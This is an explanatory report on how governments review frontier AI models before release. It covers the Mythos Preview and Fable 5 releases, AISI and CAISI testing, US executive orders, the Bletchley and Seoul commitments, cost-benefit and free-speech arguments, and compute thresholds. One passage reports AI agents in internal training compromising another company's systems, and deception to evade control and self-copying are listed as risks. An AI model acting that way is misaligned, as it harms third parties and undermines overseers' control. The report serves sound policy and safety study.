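# How governments treat frontier AI models before release

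## Frontier models before release, and how governments came to examine them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable when its developer builds it. For weeks or months after such a model first runs, the public cannot use it. During that time the developer's staff use it and test what it can do, sometimes with help from outsiders. The company then decides whether to release it to everyone, to selected users or to nobody. Since late 2023 governments have asked to take part in this process. They want to test models before release for the few dangerous abilities that worry them most, such as breaking into computer systems or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon.

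### From training to release

Claude Mythos Preview is a convenient example because its developer, the American company Anthropic, wrote down most of what happened to it before its announcement on 7 April 2026.

Developers first train the model with an automated procedure that adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a huge body of text well. A second phase, post-training, turns the result into a usable assistant. Developers save snapshots along the way and keep variants for different purposes. One variant of Mythos Preview was "helpful only", meaning it had no safeguards, the measures that keep a model from helping with dangerous requests. During training, normally only the developer's own staff have access to the model.

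Internal deployment comes next, when the company starts using the model for its own work. Anthropic's employees got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. Results during training had suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time the company held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, to gain some assurance that it would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic described this in the model's system card, the technical report that developers publish about a new model. The company also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, before finishing its risk assessment. The testers looked at hacking, manipulation of people, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

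Six weeks after employees got the model, Anthropic offered it to a group of organisations that maintain important software, but did not release it to the public. The programme was called Project Glasswing, and its terms restricted the organisations to cybersecurity work.

General release is the last stage. Anthropic decided against it for Mythos Preview and released a successor instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (9 June 2026) describes one underlying model offered as two products. Anyone can buy access to Fable 5, but a weaker model answers in its place when a query touches certain subjects, such as hacking. Anthropic set this filter to be cautious and reported that it triggers in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted, and at launch it went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, so the public release did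 not include everything the model can do.

Customers of Fable 5 send their requests to a service that Anthropic controls, so the company can still tighten a filter or close an account after release. A developer that publishes a model's weights, which are its learned parameters, gives up that control. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The developer of an open-weight model can therefore act on a bad test result only before publication.

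### Why testers have to look

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and a patient reader of the code can work out what it does. A model's skills form as training adjusts its parameters, and no current method can derive a full list of them from the trained parameters. A developer may have good reason to expect a new model to be stronger than the last one, but people have to give it tasks to find out which skills have grown and by how much.

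Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that this ability "emerged" from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. A month earlier, the company had described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. When the team asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks when the team repeated the experiment. Engineers with no security training could ask the model in the evening for a way to take over a remote machine and have a complete one by morning.

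These are a company's figures about its own product. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests and also found a marked improvement. Its staff built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which they estimated would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

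Exercises of this kind are capability evaluations, in which a tester sets tasks that stand in for a real danger and measures how far the model gets. The result depends on elicitation, the tester's effort to draw out the model's abilities through better instructions, extra tools, more computing time and sometimes further training. On the simulated network, Mythos Preview got further the more computing the testers allowed, up to their limit, and they expected the improvement to continue beyond it. A poor score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the tester did too little to elicit its abilities. Good scores also need careful interpretation. Because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, AISI declined to conclude that the model could break into well-defended systems.

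Companies also evaluate their own models. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities, compared several developers' safety policies and found that they provide for evaluations meant to draw out a model's full capabilities, typically during training, before deployment and afterwards. But these evaluations can be flawed. Anthropic admitted that it discovered oversights late in its evaluations of Mythos Preview, which had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

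AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Both bodies began as "AI Safety Institutes" in 2023 and changed their names in 2025. CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partners, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who got around them. A refusal would show only that the safeguards worked that time.

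### Bletchley, Seoul and the first American order

Government testing of this kind dates from the autumn of 2023. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, part of which concerned frontier models. On 1 and 2 November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

In the order, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from any company that was developing, or planned to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition (Federal Register, 2023) covered large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically,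 and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer released it with safeguards. Until the department worked out a better test, whether a company had to report depended on how much computing it used in training.

The companies had to report on three matters:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from intruders
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
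- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker and search for flaws, and what the company had done about the results

Until NIST issued guidance on such tests, companies were to hand over any results they had on biological weapons, software flaws and attacks, influencing real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters.

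The reporting section imposed duties to inform, but gave no official the power to test a model independently or delay its release. For legal authority, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, describes as a Cold War-era law granting the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. Because the act already existed, Biden did not need a new law from Congress. But the duties rested on an executive order, so a president could end them.

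The Bletchley undertaking was broader and less binding. Ten countries and the European Union joined, though China was not among them, and ten companies signed on, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), records their agreement that the risks of new frontier models need rigorous assessment both before and after deployment. Developers accepted responsibility for safety testing. Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders tested models built in their countries, and planned to share the results with other countries where it was safe to do so. In a press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from relying on companies alone to judge safety. The statement sets no deadlines or penalties for companies.

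Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the institute's first task was to prepare for the models due in 2024. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists that launch and the creation of an American institute among the summit's major tangible outcomes.

Around the time of the summit, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before deployment. But by late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute pre-deployment access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

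At the next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each signatory to assess the risks of its models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each also promised to set the threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it would stay below that threshold, and publish all this as a safety framework before the following summit, in France. If a company could not bring the risk below the threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

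That last promise goes further than Biden's reporting rules, which had no provision for stopping a model. Yet each company sets its own threshold, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether it has crossed that threshold. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, welcomed the commitments and added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

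The United States moved in the opposite direction when President Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had stood for less than fifteen months. Testing by agreement continued. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, and it later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's directives. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the early agreements did not cover every frontier developer and did not provide for publishing the test results. It also describes a shift in emphasis from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks.

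### The change of mood in 2026

Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview. It noted in the system card that its safety framework, of the kind promised at Seoul, had not required the decision. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and also planned to limit it to a small set of companies. Although these two developers were being careful, no American rule like Executive Order 14110 remained to cover less careful ones. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) raised the concern that other models would soon match Mythos Preview and that their developers might be less cautious.

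Within a month the White House was discussing what to do. Its cyber office met technology companies and trade groups in late April, and officials worked on a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of models before federal, state and local governments used them. On 4 May the New York Times reported that Trump was considering an executive order on government oversight of models before their public release. In *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026), AFP called this a sharp reversal of the earlier hands-off approach. Two days later Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, went further, describing in Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) a process in which companies would release models once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine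 off the American market until it is satisfied with the evidence.

Mythos Preview was not the only cause of all this. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites a source who said that the Pentagon plan was under way before the model appeared, and notes that many of the ideas under discussion had been in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. Still, the timing suggests that the model mattered, and officials kept citing it by name. The administration was also divided. Its national security officials feared a major cyberattack with AI, while its economic and technology advisers feared anything that might complicate the deployment of new models.

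The second group got much of what it wanted. An early outline of the order would have given the government 90 days to assess a model, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service describes the final text as giving it 30 days.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The review is voluntary for companies, and the order expressly rules out requiring a licence or clearance before release.

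## Why governments single out models before release

Governments usually regulate AI through its users, such as police forces or power grid operators. Executive Order 14409 and the Biden order before it start instead with the developer, when a model may have no users outside the company that built it.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) made an early case for singling out models before release. Its 24 authors, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argued that rules for sensitive sectors reach companies that obey the law but miss criminals and hostile governments, who can use the same general-purpose model. They identified three problems: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model may not hold, and models spread quickly. They concluded that regulators should step in during development as well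 as at release.

Governments can intervene before a model's release in two ways that people often confuse. Under review, officials or other outsiders test the model and tell the developer, and perhaps the state, what they found. Under mandatory approval, the developer may not release the model until an official agrees. Britain does not require approval. Developers submit models to AISI voluntarily because they find the tests useful, as Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*. Yet when the press reported in May 2026 that the White House was considering a British-style system, a commentator from the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, called such "pre-approval" a giant step backwards for innovation.

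### Abilities nobody knew about

Developers can predict fairly well how much a bigger training run will improve a model overall, but individual skills are harder to foresee. Anderljung and colleagues mention modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, all of which language models seemed to acquire suddenly as they grew. Other researchers doubt that the jumps are as abrupt as they look. Even if they are right, a model's abilities are hard to foresee, because a general-purpose model has more possible uses than anyone can test, and people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished one. For instance, they found that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers considerably.

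Someone should therefore look for a model's most dangerous abilities before it is released to the public. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a set of proposals modelled partly on nuclear controls, Belfield (2024) calls it "untenable" to discover only after training or release that a model has abilities that could do serious harm.

Testing has already changed some releases. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

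The same uncertainty gives developers a reason to release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that a company must deploy a model to a million people before it discovers some of what the model can do. If he is right, no review before release can find everything, and a longer review delays some of what the company would learn after release. Anderljung and colleagues, who quote him, want developers to repeat their risk assessments after release, for example every three months.

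### Releases that nobody can reverse

Manufacturers can recall most faulty products, as carmakers do when they discover a fault in the brakes, but a developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down their copies, which deters casual users, but a determined person will have saved the file or can find it elsewhere. According to Bengio and colleagues, the developer also cannot make people who have the weights install a later fix.

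This is why the timing of a check matters. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) state the general principle that people control an irreversible decision only if they can stop it beforehand. Anderljung and colleagues compare the problem to a newly found software flaw, which security researchers keep quiet until the affected company has a repair ready. A developer could likewise hold back a dangerous open model until it knows how to release it safely.

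The case for singling out a model before release is weaker if it stays on the company's own servers, since the company can withdraw it. But the company cannot withdraw what the model has already produced, such as a working attack on a hospital's computers. Competitors also catch up, commonly reproducing or improving on a new result within one or two years, according to Anderljung and colleagues in 2023. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025. Testing a closed frontier model can therefore give a government some notice of what anybody may soon be able to download.

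Even a limited release can become irreversible. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites against Meta's terms.

None of this shows that developers should keep their weights secret forever. Open models make AI cheaper and let academics study systems they couldn't afford to build, and Anderljung and colleagues call them an important public good. Delaying a release makes sense if someone is likely to learn something or fix a problem in the meantime, but otherwise it only postpones the same decision.

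### What the developer knows

Developers know what data they used, what went wrong during training and how the model performed in internal tests. Outsiders often do not, and they cannot find out by building their own copy because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and model security, but secrecy can also hide bad practices.

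The company that has this information also has reasons to hurry. If it spends another month on tests, it may lose customers to a less careful competitor, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. Economists call such harm an externality, and externalities are a standard argument for regulation in other industries.

Governments then face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Models improve within months, but evidence about their dangers takes longer to gather. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work or even do harm, while one that waits for proof leaves the public exposed. Their report takes no position on what governments should do, but review before release is a partial way out because it produces some of the missing evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which sets out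 points of agreement among AI researchers from different countries, makes a similar case for reporting by frontier developers. Not knowing how dangerous a model is gives a government good reason to examine it, though much less reason to forbid it.

The state has information to offer too. Companies do not have its classified intelligence about who might attack them and how.

### Defenders, thieves and accidents

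A model that is better at finding software flaws helps both the people who maintain software and the people who want to break into it, so whoever gets the model first has an advantage. Delaying public release for some weeks lets maintainers use it first, which was the idea behind Project Glasswing. The same reasoning applies to biology, where companies that make DNA to order could use the time to improve their screening for dangerous sequences. In both cases, the delay helps only if defenders act during it.

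The risk of theft is a reason for governments to act even earlier, because a thief would get the model without the company's filters and account checks. RAND, an American research institute, grades AI developers' security from one to five. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached level three, which would probably stop organised cybercriminals or a disloyal employee. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights by December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

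Models can also do damage while their developer is still testing them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests compromised parts of another company's systems between May and July 2026. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July.

These cases support rules on security and reporting during development, but they give little support to a rule that applies only at release. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says extra barriers to release would do nothing about risks from internal use. They would also lengthen the time in which the company has the model and independent experts do not, she says in comments reproduced by Encode, an AI policy group.

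### A cost and benefit example

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of new frontier models would each cause $100 billion of harm if released without review, and that review catches half of these models and prevents the harm. Out of 100 models, two would be harmful and review would stop one of them. This would prevent $100 billion of harm, or $1 billion for each model reviewed.

Review also has costs. Say that the delay costs $300 million per model. Say also that reviewers wrongly hold up one harmless model in twenty, at a cost of $4 billion each time, which comes to about $200 million per model on average. Review then costs $500 million per model and leaves a net gain of $500 million. In general:

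net gain per model = (share of models that are dangerous × harm from each × share that review catches) − cost of delay − cost of false alarms

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Harm prevented per model | Net result per model |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | gain of $500 million |
| 0.2% of models are dangerous | $100 million | loss of $400 million |
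| Each dangerous model causes $20 billion of harm | $200 million | loss of $300 million |
| Review catches one dangerous model in ten | $200 million | loss of $300 million |
| Each dangerous model causes $1 trillion of harm | $10 billion | gain of $9.5 billion |

With costs of $500 million, review breaks even when about 1% of models are dangerous. Nobody knows whether the true share is higher or lower. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on the risks of frontier AI and describes the methods for foreseeing misuse as immature.

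Supporters and critics of review disagree most about the harm. Supporters are concerned with rare catastrophes, and a small chance of a trillion-dollar loss outweighs almost any plausible cost of delay. Critics want to count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. If a competitor will release an equally capable model next month, stopping this one prevents about a month's worth of harm. Supporters can answer, as Bengio and colleagues note, that each release in a series may look acceptable next to the last one while the series as a whole raises the total risk a great deal.

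The case for review is also stronger when a release cannot be reversed. Suppose a company can withdraw a closed model after it has done a fifth of the damage. The harm falls to $20 billion, and in this example review no longer pays for itself. For an open-weight model, review still pays for itself, because the developer cannot correct a mistake after release and the harm stays at $100 billion. Developers of open models tend to dislike this conclusion. The argument for treating the two kinds of model differently would weaken if the harm came all at once, as it might with a biological weapon, because withdrawing a closed model would then be useless too.

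The share of dangerous models that review catches depends on the quality of the tests and on what happens afterwards. A voluntary review prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result. Official approval does not depend on the developer's goodwill, but it makes false alarms more harmful because the company cannot overrule a mistaken reviewer.

Delay is the one drawback for which there is at least an example. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June 2026 at the government's request, and the administration had cleared it for a broad launch by 8 July. The delay lasted less than two weeks. A 90-day review, as in the early outline of Executive Order 14409, would hurt a developer far more in a market where companies release new models every few months.

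### Does the danger lie in the model or in its use?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that nobody can declare a model safe or unsafe by examining it, because safety depends mostly on who uses the model and where. A phishing email, for example, asks the reader to open an attachment, and only the attachment is malicious. The model that writes the email has no access to the attachment, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask are ordinary biology questions, and the hard part is the laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong outside the model, for instance in email scanners.

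In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe the disagreement as one between two traditions. Safety engineers normally assess a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on a particular kind of road. Frontier AI researchers look "upstream", at what the model could do in any setting.

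Both views fit Mythos Preview. Anthropic dealt with the danger by choosing the model's users and restricting them to security work, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor would approach it. But it knew this was necessary because it had tested the model. The case also shows how quickly estimates of marginal risk go out of date. In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws. Two years later, Mythos Preview was turning dozens of such flaws into working attacks.

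Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against mandatory approval, at least when officials approve a model without considering its users. Their argument does not count against testing, and they want more of it as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They also make a good argument for having outsiders lead the testing. A developer that looked hard for ways to misuse its model might find some that it could not fix, and would then have to release the model knowing about them. They write of developers, "It is much better for them to not find out in the first place".

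### Rival countries and large firms

If American companies wait for reviewers while Chinese companies do not, the United States may lose its lead. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow development if they think others will not do the same. Companies might also move within a country to wherever the rules are lightest. Anderljung and colleagues reply that a government can apply its rules to every model offered to its residents, so a company would gain little by moving unless it also gave up that market.

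The broader worry is harder to dismiss, but it is about delay, and a review need not cause much. Testers can work while the developer runs its own tests, and the company can go on using the model and training the next one. During a delay, the company loses income from customers, and some influence abroad if foreigners choose a rival's model. A review that includes security advice may even protect the company's lead, since a rival that steals the weights catches up at once. The objection therefore applies mainly to slow reviews, whether voluntary or mandatory, and much less to short ones that run alongside the company's own tests.

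Licences could also concentrate AI in a few large companies, because a start-up may not be able to afford the lawyers and testing department that a large company can. Officials who depend on those companies for expertise might come to share their point of view, which is known as regulatory capture. Anderljung and colleagues list both dangers themselves. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* summarises the usual reply, that only a handful of rich companies can build frontier models, so the rules would place few or no burdens on anyone else. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what development does.

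This reply works as long as the rules apply only to frontier models. Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper over time, so a fixed rule will eventually cover companies that aren't rich. Anderljung and colleagues concede that if millions of people could one day build such models, governments might need a different approach.

The concern about large firms applies mainly to licensing, since a small developer can decline a voluntary review. But voluntary review is also unfair, because a careful company that accepts the delay loses customers to a careless one that doesn't. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the heads of the largest laboratories said in September 2026 that the pace was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Competition is therefore a reason to make review compulsory, though also to keep it short.

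Mandatory approval also gives officials a power they could abuse, for instance by delaying a model from a company that has annoyed the president. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want checks and balances. They would also reserve licensing for the most dangerous models, where other methods look inadequate.

### Prior approval and free speech

In the United States, requiring government permission before release may be unconstitutional. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, where the state must approve speech before it is published. They presume it is unlawful unless the government can show something like a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Free-speech groups think AI deserves the same protection as older media. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) compares AI to the printing press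 and the camera. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that most current proposals restrict speech because of its content and would fail strict scrutiny, one of the hardest tests a law can face in court.

TechFreedom's examples, bans on AI companions for children and on expert advice from chatbots, concern what a model may say. A rule about models that can break into computer networks looks more like a rule about dangerous equipment, and a court might treat it as one. It might also decide that publishing weights is speech. The government's best defence would then be that nobody can undo the danger once the weights are published, since this comes closest to the "irreparable" harm that courts look for. The government would still have to show that the danger was direct and immediate, which is difficult before anyone has used the model.

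This objection is strongest against mandatory approval, but it could also apply to compulsory reporting. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that even laws requiring companies to disclose information may violate the amendment, with California as an early test. Reviews that companies genuinely agree to should not raise this problem, and the American doctrine does not apply in Europe or China.

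It can be hard to tell whether a company's agreement is genuine. When the White House intervened over Mythos in 2026, it had no specific authority to block the model and no set threshold for doing so. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that doing so would have harmed its relations with the government. The article accepts that companies should not decide alone how to deploy such models, but considers this a poor way for the government to be involved. It quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A company in that position faces much of the pressure of mandatory approval but has no written rule to challenge in court.

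## Which models the rules cover

The White House had no set threshold when it intervened over Mythos. A written rule needs one so that developers can tell whether it covers their next model. Governments have used four kinds of test: the amount of computing used in training, the developer's revenue, the model's measured abilities, and an official's decision. Several rules combine them.

| Test | Rules and figures | When the developer knows | Main gap |
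|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Executive Order 14110 (revoked): more than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53: more than 10^26. EU AI Act: more than 10^25 | Before training starts | Efficient models below the line |
| Revenue | SB 53, for its heavier duties: more than $500 million in the previous calendar year | Before training starts | Dangerous models from small companies |
| Measured capability | Executive Order 14409: a classified level of cyber capability | Once there is a model to test | Dangers outside the tests |
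| Official designation | EU AI Act: decision of the European Commission. Executive Order 14409: determination by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | When the official decides | Models that officials do not know about |

### Compute and revenue

Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion). An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, presumably because a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Owners of computing clusters had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is enough to reach 10^26 in under twelve days at full speed.

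California kept the threshold of 10^26 operations in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), its frontier AI law of September 2025. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the law's definitions. The total includes computing used for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, a later phase of training in which the model attempts tasks and an automated process rewards the good attempts. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run of that size. It must itself use, or intend to use, that much computing, so a start-up that slightly adjusts another company's frontier model is not covered.

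The strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a rich company cannot avoid the duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. Amendments removed models below the compute threshold from the California bill entirely, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

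The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and gives it a different legal role. The Act's stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has these capabilities, though its developer can argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as a developer in its own right if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original's training.

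Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance, which partly addresses the concern that regulation favours large firms. But because revenue measures the company rather than the model, a new company could raise billions from investors, train a frontier model before it had sold anything, and face only the lighter duties in California. In the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

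### Estimating the compute

Developers can count the operations in a training run fairly accurately. Anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can also make a rough estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Training uses about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so for them the formula uses the number of active parameters rather than the total.

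Take a hypothetical model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25

This model is 4% below the Californian threshold and at almost ten times the European one. If it were trained on 42 trillion tokens, its training compute would reach 1.008 × 10^26 operations and California would count it as a frontier model. A developer could avoid the law by leaving out about a twentieth of that data, probably without making the model much worse.

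Someone who knows more about the hardware than about the model can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the running time. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 60 days, perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

The first formula covers only pretraining, the phase in which the model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, where the model may write many long attempts at a task before the developer adjusts any of its parameters. In the example, reinforcement learning that used only about 4% as much computing as pretraining would push the total over 10^26. California counts reinforcement learning, so a developer that relied on the formula alone could wrongly conclude that it was exempt.

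The formula also misses computing that went into another model. A developer can have a large model write training data for a smaller one, or train the smaller one to imitate it (distillation). The small model then gains some of the large one's ability while adding little to its own total. For this reason, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) leaves distilled models out of its estimate of how training compute relates to capability. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes the generation of synthetic data in the total, but California's definition does not mention it.

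No training threshold counts the computing used to run the finished model. On AISI's simulated company network, Mythos Preview got further when testers allowed it more computing, even though its parameters hadn't changed. A user with a large budget can therefore get more dangerous work out of the same model than a user with a small budget.

### How well the compute line tracks the frontier

The most direct evidence against the American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, relays a clarification from Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the total includes reinforcement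 learning and other post-training. Some of the year's leading models therefore fell outside California's definition of a frontier model.

"Most" still allows for exceptions. In the same LessWrong thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov wrote that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and guessed that only some of the weaker Opus models were below that threshold. If even one model is above it, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53, but duties that apply to a particular frontier model would not extend to its models below the threshold. The disclosure also does not rule out that the models exceed the European threshold, because a model could use much less than 10^26 operations and still be well above 10^25.

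According to Kaplan's article, public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, so an outsider relying on them could have believed that the law covered a model when it did not. This weakens another argument for compute thresholds, that outsiders can check them. In practice, a regulator would need the developer's own records.

Frontier models can stay below the compute threshold because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. To produce this estimate, they combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They measured how much capability rises with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differed in size but shared a training method.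 They then attributed the remaining improvement at the frontier to better methods.

The time it takes for a capability that costs 10^26 operations to cost only 10^25 is then:

ln 10 ÷ ln 6 = 2.30 ÷ 1.79 ≈ 1.3 years

So a developer could match a model that needs 10^26 operations in December 2026 with a model that needs 10^25 in the spring of 2028. But the estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three Llama families give different answers:

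| Yearly efficiency gain | Time for the cost to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 1× (no gain, bottom of the range) | never |
| 4× (using Llama 2) | 1.7 years |
| 6× (central estimate) | 1.3 years |
| 20× (using Llama 3.1) | 9 months |
| 50× (top of the range) | 7 months |

Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result, which they cannot explain. The lowest rate in the range also looks unlikely, because Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities. At any of the rates in between, a threshold that legislators set today will be badly out of date within a couple of years.

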